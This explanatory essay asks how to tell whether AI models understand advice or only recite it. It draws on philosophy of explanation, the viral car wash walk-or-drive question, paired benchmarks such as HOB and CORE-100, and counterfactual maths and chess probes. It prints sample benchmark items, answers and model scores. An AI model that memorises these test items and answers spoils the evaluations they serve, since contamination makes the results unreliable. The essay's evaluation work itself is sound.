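# How to tell whether an AI model understands its advice or only repeats it

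## Knowing a rule and knowing why it holds

A correct answer alone doesn't show whether an AI model understands its advice or only repeats it. Most adults have heard that you should never pour water on burning oil, and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) will say so at once to anyone who describes an oil pan in flames. The advice is right, but a person or a program could give it with no idea of what water does to hot oil.

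Water is heavier than oil, so it sinks to the bottom of the pan. There the heat turns it to steam almost instantly, and the steam throws the burning oil up and out. The St. Louis Department of Public Safety's *Refresher Course* (2012) describes how instructors at a firefighting school used to demonstrate this. One of them, in a fire suit, tossed an eight-ounce cup of water onto a burning deep fryer from the end of a ten-foot pole, and a fireball 30 feet high went up. The Royal Society of Chemistry has a classroom version with a test tube of water and a crucible of oil, which makes a ball of fire about a metre high. (Its notes also give the official British advice for a real chip-pan fire, which is to leave it alone, get out and call 999.)

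Someone who knows why water shouldn't go on burning oil can work out cases that the rule doesn't cover. If paper is burning in the same pan, with no oil, water can safely put the fire out, because there is no hot liquid for it to sink through. Milk on burning oil would be as bad as water, because milk is mostly water. Someone who knows only the rule may refuse to put water on the paper, because a fire in a pan reminds them of the warning. Or they may correctly use water, but only because the rule happened to contain the word "oil".

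Philosophers say the first person has "understanding why", which means they grasp the reason for a fact well enough to apply that reason to other cases.

### What understanding why consists of

Plato draws this distinction in his dialogue *Meno*, where Socrates compares two guides. One knows the road to the city of Larissa. The other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Both get their travellers to Larissa, so Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away if nobody tied them down. He says that true opinions also run away until their owner "makes them fast with causal reasoning" (English translation in the Perseus digital library).

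The two guides will do equally well as long as travellers ask only for Larissa, by the usual road. A test can show a difference between them only when something changes, for instance when a flood closes the road.

In *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention*, the philosopher of science James Woodward (1997) makes the link between reasons and changes exact. Woodward argues that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have differed under other conditions. It therefore answers what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions. In one example, the formula that gives the actual strength of an electric field also gives the strength the field would have had under different conditions.

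Hitchcock and Woodward argue that the generality that matters for explanation concerns other states the same object might have been in, such as this pan with paper in it or with the oil still cold, rather than how many objects a rule covers, such as every pan of burning oil in every kitchen. They measure the depth of an explanation by the range of changes over which its generalisation holds. The account doesn't require fine physical detail. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, observes that high-level causes meet Woodward's condition just as well as microscopic ones. A cook who can say that the water sinks and boils has an explanation without mentioning molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* also covers two rival accounts, but Woodward's has the advantage that it can be turned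 directly into test questions.

Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, looked at the person who has the explanation. Call the fact p and the reason for it q. On Hills's account, which Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes in full, a person who understands why p has six abilities:

1. to follow someone else's explanation of p;
2. to explain p in their own words;
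3. to conclude that p, or probably p, on learning q;
4. to reach a similar but different conclusion, p*, on learning a similar but different fact, q*;
5. to name q as the explanation, given p;
6. to name q* as the explanation, given p*.

Someone with a good memory and some skill at paraphrase could largely fake four of these abilities. Abilities 4 and 6 are harder to fake because they require judging a case that the person may never have met. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) gives the example of someone who grasps why giving money to charity is good, and so can also draw conclusions about similar cases, such as a charity that is not very efficient.

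Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities are anything more than knowledge. According to Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, Sliwa holds that understanding why something is so is simply knowing enough about why it is so. Sullivan and Hu argue that even plain knowledge of a cause requires abilities like those on Hills's list. Hu's example is a child who believes that a toy car is moving because she pushed it. If she has no idea what would have happened had she not pushed it, Hu says, she does not really know that her push is the cause.

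Morita's reply bears on how to write a test. The question "What if you had not pushed the car?" checks only whether the child has the concept of a cause, since "q causes p" implies that without q there would have been no p. Harder questions separate knowing from understanding. Morita borrows an example from Sullivan in which a fire marshal tells a homeowner that old 9-volt batteries started a house fire, and the homeowner tells a young daughter. The daughter now knows the cause, but she may be unable to work out that AA batteries would not have started the fire, or that tape across the tops of the batteries might have prevented it. By the same argument, asking a chatbot what would have happened if nobody had poured water on the oil is a poor test, and asking about milk or paper is a better one. Sliwa's view leads to much the same tests, because on that view a person who understands can distinguish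 the way the world is from more of the ways it might have been.

Both camps also agree that understanding comes in degrees. On Hills's view this is because, as Croce points out, a person can be more or less able to explain something or draw the right conclusion. On Sliwa's view, understanding grows with the amount a person knows. Understanding is also specific to a topic. Croce describes a patient who learns from a doctor that acid reflux can make asthma worse, and who knows this without understanding the mechanism. The same patient might understand oil fires perfectly well. When we ask whether a model "understands", we therefore need to ask which piece of advice it understands and how large a change in the facts it can handle.

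Causal understanding is the kind of understanding that matters most for advice. It is the ability to say how the right answer would change if the facts that make it right changed, and to act on that.

### Cached answers

The vocabulary for the alternative comes from three 2007 blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning. *Cached Thoughts* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with the slowness of neurons, which fire at most 200 times a second. A programmer with hardware that slow would store the results of earlier work and look them up when needed, which computer scientists call caching. Yudkowsky guesses that most human thinking consists of such lookups. The post retells the story of a man whose know-it-all neighbour once remarked that the way to remove a chimney is to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop a level, knock those out too, and repeat until the chimney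 is gone. Years later the man had a chimney to remove, and he followed the remembered advice without examining it, with bad results.

In *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a teacher who shows students a metal plate next to a radiator. The side facing away from the radiator is the warmer one, and the teacher asks why. A student offers, "because of heat conduction?" That phrase has been the right answer to other questions that term, but it doesn't explain this one, because heat conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer. A student who had applied the idea would have noticed that something was odd. Yudkowsky calls a phrase that a student uses in this way a password.

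The third post, *Truly Part of You* (Yudkowsky, 2007), suggests testing any piece of knowledge by asking, "Could I regenerate it if it vanished from my mind?" A program that has only recorded that seven plus six is thirteen could not regenerate that fact if it were deleted. Someone who learned "two plus four equals six" as a brute fact also can't use it to work out two plus five. The post builds on computer scientist Drew McDermott's criticism of early AI programs, which stored statements such as "happiness is a state of mind" under English labels. McDermott advised programmers to replace the labels with meaningless codes and see whether they still admired the system.

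The regeneration test has a limit. As the commenter Logos01 pointed out under *[SEQ RERUN] Truly Part of You*, nobody can derive a stranger's given name from a model of the world. Some facts have no reason behind them that a person could use, so they can only be memorized. The contrast between understanding and repetition applies to advice that does have a reason, such as the advice about oil.

A cached answer is a correct answer recalled by matching a kind of question to a kind of reply, without using the reason that makes it correct. Such answers are often quick and safe to act on, and a person facing a kitchen fire doesn't need to think through the physics of steam. Relying on them becomes a problem when the question looks familiar but the reason no longer applies.

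### What one correct answer is worth

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on scores for its replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

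A model can predict warnings against putting water on burning oil by storing the warning, or by representing how water, oil and heat behave, which would also help it predict a lot of other text. These warnings often include the explanation, so the model may have stored that too. A fluent account of water sinking and turning to steam therefore doesn't prove that the model represents the underlying physics.

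The same difficulty applies to the model's visible reasoning. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. These steps can help a model reach answers it would otherwise miss. But a model also learns to write them through training, so a line about steam in a chain of thought may come from memory, just as the final answer may.

Test questions or their answers can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A model that was trained on an exam question can get it right the way a student with a stolen answer sheet can, and the published questions from well-known tests are on many websites.

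A little arithmetic shows how much a correct answer is worth. Suppose that a model either understands a piece of advice or recites it, and that the two are equally likely at the start. (Since understanding comes in degrees, this is a simplification.) Suppose also that a model that understands gets the familiar question right 95% of the time, and a model that recites gets it right 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these two rates:

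odds after the answer = odds before × (rate if the model understands ÷ rate if it recites)

The starting odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the new odds are about 1.06 to 1. The correct answer therefore raises the probability of understanding from 50% to about 51%.

Another version of the question removes the reason for the warning, for example by having paper burn in the pan. If a model that understands gets this version right 90% of the time, and a model that recites gets it right only 10% of the time because it mostly repeats the warning, then a correct answer is 9 times as likely from the model that understands. One correct answer would raise the probability that a model understands from 50% to 90%.

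| What the model does | Rate if it understands | Rate if it recites | Ratio | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, right | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Familiar question, wrong | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Variant, right | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Variant, wrong | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

This ratio measures how much evidence a test provides. At these rates, it would take 41 correct answers in a row to familiar questions to match the evidence from one correct answer to the variant, even assuming that each answer is independent evidence. If the model has memorised the whole exam, the 40 answers after the first add almost nothing.

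The variant alone can't catch a model that always approves of water, which would get the burning paper right every time but would also tell people to throw water on burning oil. Researchers therefore often use a minimal pair, two versions of a question that differ only in the one fact that determines the right answer, and check whether the model gets both right. The question can be as ordinary as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. If the two answers are independent, the rates above mean that a model that understands gets both right about 86% of the time, and a model that recites does so 9% of the time. The ratio rises only slightly, to 9.5, but the model that always approves of water now fails.

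Contamination lowers the ratio because once a variant has circulated for long enough, a model can memorize its answer along with the original warning. If this raises a reciting model's success rate on the burning paper from 10% to 80%, the ratio falls from 9 to about 1.1, and a correct answer raises the probability of understanding to only 53%.

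## The car wash question and paired testing

On 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, which would have left him at the car wash without his car. The post reached Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where it drew 943 comments, according to Jo (2026), *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Some readers connected the mistake with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a reasoning program can identify which of countless unstated facts matter.

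*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) describes a larger trial by Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Opper made each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times, and five got it right every time, while 33 never did. The usual reason given for "walk" was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive", a better result than most of the models achieved.

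Some of the right answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with moving the car. Perplexity's Sonar model first answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In ten further runs it made the same argument every time but concluded "walk". Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, answered "drive" in all ten runs, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in four. The smaller model may have accounted for something that the larger one usually missed, or it may just recommend driving a lot.

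### Why "drive" is ambiguous

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these possibilities by changing the errand. Suppose the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes into account whether the car has to be there will recommend walking, while one that favours driving by default will still recommend driving. As with the burning oil and the burning paper, most of the evidence comes from the answer to the changed question.

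Li and colleagues call the original version Active, because an unstated requirement (the hidden constraint) applies, and they call the edited version Removed. The "constraint-heavy" action is the one that the constraint would demand, which here is driving. Two rates describe how a model behaves on such pairs:

- p_A is how often the model chooses the constraint-heavy action in the Active version, where it is right.
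- p_R is how often the model chooses it in the Removed version, where it is wrong.

An ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) contains only Active questions, so the accuracy it reports is p_A. Under-activation is the rate at which a model misses a constraint that applies, 1 − p_A. Over-activation is the rate at which it obeys a constraint that doesn't apply, p_R. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

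S = p_A − p_R

A model that always follows the constraint when it applies, and never otherwise, has a selectivity of 1. Any model that ignores the constraint scores 0. Li and colleagues also convert selectivity into a balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) ÷ 2

Subtracting this from ordinary accuracy gives the amount by which an ordinary benchmark flatters the model:

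p_A − balanced accuracy = p_A − ½ × (p_A + 1 − p_R)
= ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]
= ½ × (over-activation − under-activation)

Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates a model's performance whenever the model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. In the extreme case, a model that always answers "drive" gets every Active question right and every Removed question wrong, so its ordinary accuracy is 100% but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. On Li and colleagues' paired benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18.

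| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Ordinary minus balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Always says "walk" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Perfectly selective | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy counts both errors equally, although driving 50 metres to buy a gift card does less harm than arriving at a car wash without the car. It measures whether a model responds to the reason, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the model's mistakes would do.

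### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can read the exact probability such a model assigns to each possible next word, instead of collecting and counting many answers. The team scored each question by the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive". A score of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and a score of +2 means "walk" is about seven times as likely as "drive".

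They then placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash scores would stay at the same level below zero at every distance. None of the seven models' scores did this. Their car wash scores fell as the distance grew, much as their coffee shop scores did, but from a lower starting point.

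Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, switched from walking to driving at 10 kilometres for coffee and at 1 kilometre for the car wash. The purpose of the trip moved its answer in the right direction, but its answer still favoured walking to a car wash 800 metres away. Six of the seven models made this kind of mistake, switching to driving for the car wash at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

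The correlation between the car wash and coffee shop curves was at least 0.80 for every model, and Li and colleagues found the same with a petrol station and a tyre shop. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. A falling curve isn't necessarily a mistake either, since someone who knows that the car must come along has an additional reason to drive if the car wash is 10 kilometres away. The clearest sign of trouble is that six models preferred walking at short distances, even though walking can't get the car washed.

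The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was right mainly because its preference for walking is weak. Even for coffee 10 metres away it only slightly preferred to walk, so a small effect from the constraint was enough to change its answer to driving. The tyre shop result supports their interpretation, because at 10 metres GPT-OSS-120B preferred to walk there, even though the car needed the tyre. The result also depends on how the question is asked. These scores come from a single word that the model would give without writing anything first. In Opper's trial, where it had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B said "drive" only once in ten runs.

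### Five kinds of hidden constraint

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. A heuristic is a simple rule, such as "if it's close, walk", that works in common cases but fails in some others. Each of HOB's 142 main scenarios combines a tempting cue (something is near, quick or cheap, or has a name that sounds right) with one of five kinds of unstated constraint. Each of fourteen models answered every prompt ten times.

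| Constraint | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car shouldn't be driven on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence constraints, the kind in the car wash question, were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Meta's Llama 4 Scout got only 29% of them right. Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue, as it had in the distance sweeps. In 19 scenarios that Li and colleagues wrote with strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

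Average accuracy was 74% on HOB's versions with the constraint removed, compared with 84% on the main scenarios. That suggests over-activation, but these versions don't form true minimal pairs with the originals. The two differ in length by ten words on average, and when Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs, only four met the standard they set for their next benchmark.

### One hundred matched pairs

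That benchmark, CORE-100, consists of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by one small edit. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes whether a person can carry the object. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios and had five people judge each version, and no one saw both versions of a scenario. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five people judging each version agreed on its best action and two auditors who compared the versions found that only the intended fact had changed.

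Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Rank by ordinary accuracy | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
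| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | | |

Every model over-applied constraints more often than it missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of all ten, by 4 to 11 percentage points relative to balanced accuracy. Under balanced accuracy, DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth place to second, GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth. Claude usually chose the constraint-heavy action in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios, and it did not usually miss the constraint in any. The order among the top five models is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap.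 The tendency to over-apply constraints is much more certain, because the gap between ordinary and balanced accuracy was statistically significant for each model.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, which makes people look more consistent than they would on a new set of scenarios.

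The models also still made the car wash mistake. Across the ten models, p_A was 73% for presence constraints and between 92% and nearly 100% for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-heavy action in only 47% of its answers to the Active presence questions. One scenario asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Over-activation varied less across the five kinds, from 19% to 28%.

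Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. Selectivity measures whether an answer follows the constraint, but a model could answer correctly for couches and lamps just by using a stored association between couches and vans. A forced choice is also narrower than ordinary advice, where a model can say "walk, unless you need the car there". The results apply to versions of the models from July 2026, which their developers may since have changed.

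In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal activity of two open-weight models whether the constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models know the constraint but often fail to use it. However, the two versions of a question contain different words, so the classifier may have detected the wording rather than the constraint. The researchers also copied internal activity from a run on a prompt that stated the constraint into a run on a prompt that didn't. This pushed Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

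### Prompts that seem to help

Several researchers have tried to fix the car wash mistake by adding instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" 100 times out of 100 when given a short structured prompt, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the rate fell to 0% in one and 30% in the other. Neither study tested the model on an errand that doesn't need the car.

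An instruction that makes a model choose the constraint-heavy action everywhere will raise p_A and p_R together. This looks like an improvement when measured on an ordinary benchmark, but selectivity doesn't change. Li and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of instruction on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios, with four models. The instructions told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, or to break the goal into steps or resources.

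Of these 12 combinations, only breaking the goal into steps for DeepSeek R1 clearly increased selectivity, by 0.04. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged but raised its over-activation by 5 points. Yet on HOB the same instruction had seemed to help GPT-5.4, raising the share of prompts it got right all ten times from 66% to 75%.

Llama 4 Scout's results show how such a total can mislead. Its overall HOB score rose from 51% to 58% with the instruction to list conditions, but all of that gain came from questions where the constraint was absent. On questions where the constraint applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, the score fell from 67% to 57%.

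Li and colleagues also told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. They analysed this instruction separately because it reveals much of what the test is about. With it, DeepSeek R1 answered as if the constraint nearly always applied. Its over-activation rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

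Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about prompting in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 questions about impossible plans, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and included numbers that a model might start calculating with. The best of their 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and rejected the plan 55% of the time. They also tried three warnings on two models, and each warning improved the results substantially. But every question involves an impossible plan, so a warning that made a model suspicious of all plans would score just as well.

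Wu and colleagues also went back to cases where a model had noticed the problem and helped anyway, and asked about the relevant fact separately from the task. Four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. That isn't very surprising, since the models had already noticed the problem, but it shows that a model can state a fact correctly and still give advice that ignores it, which falls short of the kind of causal understanding at issue here.

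### A grader that marked right answers wrong

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and this can distort a paired test. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose correct marks they already knew. When GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 correctly. Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the same description of the hidden constraint for both versions of each scenario, as a test designer might do to save work. With that description, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong.

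A grader like this records over-activation where there is none, which may explain why two studies conflict. Li, Krishnan and Padman used a language model as their grader and found that telling models to think step by step lowered accuracy on Removed questions by 40 to 64 points for Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B. *The Model Says Walk* tested the same four models with a similar instruction, but used a simple program to read off the chosen option, and found changes of about one point or less. The studies also used different questions and answer formats, so the grader may not account for the whole difference.

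### Whether the question is fair

IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* describes a common complaint that the question is unclear and the people asking it are to blame. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, treats the question as a test of whether a model can work out what the user means. The complaint has some merit, because people who ask "walk or drive?" usually regard both as possible, and nobody with a dirty car at home would need to ask. A cooperative listener might therefore conclude that the car is already at the car wash.

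The models' explanations mostly don't fit this defence. Wunderlich reports that they recommended walking because driving such a short distance is wasteful. If the car were already at the car wash, the user normally couldn't drive there, so the efficiency of driving wouldn't come up. Claude Opus 4.5's answer fits better, because it advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

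The human evidence for the original question is weaker than its fame would suggest. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's poll said "walk". HOB's basic car wash scenario also seems to have failed the validation for CORE-100, since its identifier, A1-001, is on the list of scenarios that Li and colleagues rejected after one rewrite. A scenario could fail because the raters disagreed about the answer or were unsure of it, because they found the wording unnatural, or because an auditor noticed a second difference.

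For the 100 scenarios that passed, however, the raters chose the constraint-heavy action in 96.5% of their judgements of the Active versions and only 9.8% of those of the Removed versions. They found some of the wording odd, rating the naturalness of the Active versions at about 4 out of 5 on average and that of the Removed versions between 3.3 and 3.6. Li and colleagues had planned to require an average of 4, but lowered this to 3 when they saw that 4 would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

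So unnatural wording is a poor explanation for the car wash mistake, which occurs in the more natural versions. It might explain some of the over-activation, if models answer odd questions as though there were an unstated catch. The human raters over-applied the constraint less often than any of the ten models on the same questions, but they had also, in effect, chosen those questions.

Stating the constraint explicitly raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on Active questions from about 80% to 97%, while adding an irrelevant clause of the same length had no effect. This result doesn't show whether the model had overlooked the constraint or misunderstood the speaker, because we would expect the same improvement in either case.

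### Newer models

CORE-100 doesn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks tested these and other models in May. He used ordinary chat apps, put the car wash 100 feet away, and asked once per setting. GPT-5.5 failed with its "thinking" setting off and passed with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode and passed in its other two, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three modes. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer word for word, so Horrocks treats these as one failure rather than four.

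Models also split in two undated polls by Opper. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In a smaller poll, GPT-5.5 answered "walk", while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 answered "drive". None of these tests included an errand like the gift card, so they don't show whether a model that answered "drive" registered the need for the car or just tends to recommend driving.

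A third way to get the answer right is to have memorised it. Danilevsky told IBM that the challenge no longer works because the question is on Reddit and models have learned it. GPT-5.5's failures show that this isn't true of every model, but a model that says "drive" today may have learned the answer from the many discussions of the original post. Li and colleagues accept that such contamination may have raised some of their Active scores. Paired scoring partly corrects for this, because a model that has memorised "drive" and repeats it when someone wants a gift card will get only one of the two versions right.

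## Familiar puzzles and maths problems with changed details

The gift card question will stop being useful once models have memorised its answer too. Researchers therefore also write questions unlike anything a model is likely to have seen, and answering these correctly is called transfer.

How much transfer proves depends on how different the new question is from the old ones. In one competition problem, ten people sit at a round table and someone picks three of them at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting side by side. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. In ten of these the three sit side by side, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10 ÷ 120, or 1/12.

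With twelve people at the table, the same method gives 12 ÷ 220, or 3/55. This change would catch a student who had memorised "1/12", but not one who had memorised the method. With three people at the table, the method gives 3 ÷ 1, or 3, which is impossible because a probability can't be more than 1. The method counts the same group three times, once for each person in the middle. A student who knows why the method works would notice this and answer that the three are certain to be side by side.

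Both changes replace a single number, but only the second makes the method fail. Unsolved problems are further along the scale and have no known answer to memorise.

| What changes | What a pass shows | What a failure may show |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | The model didn't just recall the answer | It recalled the old answer, or made a slip |
| A condition or rule | It didn't just repeat the old method | It kept the old method, misread the change, or found the new task harder |
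| The problem is unsolved | It had no existing solution to recall | Very little, because experts have failed too |

### New names and numbers

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which turns school word problems into templates with new names and numbers. They found that models did worse when only the numbers changed. Srivastava and colleagues did the same with problems from MATH, a well-known collection of American competition questions, and reported a relative drop in accuracy of between 58% and 80%.

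Newer models do much better at this step. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. After a simple edit, usually a new number, the original solution method still works. A hard edit changes just as little text but requires a different method. Both edits change the answer.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. Most lost only a few percentage points on the simple edits, and OpenAI's o1-mini lost none. The exception was MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in maths. MATH has separate problems for training and testing, and MetaMath solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. After simple edits, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the answers changed, as we would expect if it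 had memorised them.

### Edits that break the method

In the hard version of the round table problem, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter was sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be side by side, which has a probability of 1/12. The second presenter must also be in the middle, which has a probability of 1/3 because each of the three is equally likely to be there. The answer is 1/12 × 1/3, or 1/36.

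Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that all three had to be side by side, but then turned the new problem back into the old one and answered 1/12. When Huang and colleagues repeated the question 20 times, the model got it right half the time. They attributed 30% of its mistakes to this kind of memorisation.

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
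|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21% | 8% | 6% |

Memorised methods explain only part of these drops, because most hard edits also make the problem itself harder. Larger numbers may rule out trying every case, for example, or a polynomial may no longer factorise. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers. They estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though with so few answers these figures are rough. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard version, because it copied the example without adapting it to the changes.

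Difficulty does not explain the errors on the round table problem well, because the changed version needs only one more multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do that multiplication, since it solved the problem in half of its attempts, but it did not reliably check whether the old method still applied.

### Addition in base 9 and chess with swapped pieces

A more thorough change is to alter the rules of a whole activity. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks, including addition, programming, chess and playing guitar chords. Their questions are counterfactual probes, which change a fact and ask what follows.

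The addition task changed the number base. We normally count in base 10 and carry when a column reaches ten. In base 9 there is no digit 9, and we carry when a column reaches nine. So 27 + 36 is 63 in base 10 but 64 in base 9, because 7 + 6 makes one nine with four left over. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure.

When told to think step by step, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. Not knowing what "base 9" meant can explain only a small part of the drop. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking which number comes after a given one, a much easier question about the same rule, and GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9.

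The chess result is even clearer. GPT-4 had to judge whether four-move openings were legal, and half of them were, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 88% with the normal starting position but 54% when the knights and bishops swapped places, even though it gave those pieces' new positions correctly every time. It could state the changed fact but couldn't use it, like the models that stated the relevant fact about a plan and still gave bad advice.

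Familiarity seems to matter more than the size of the change. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but bases 8 and 16 appear more often in text because programmers use them. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11.

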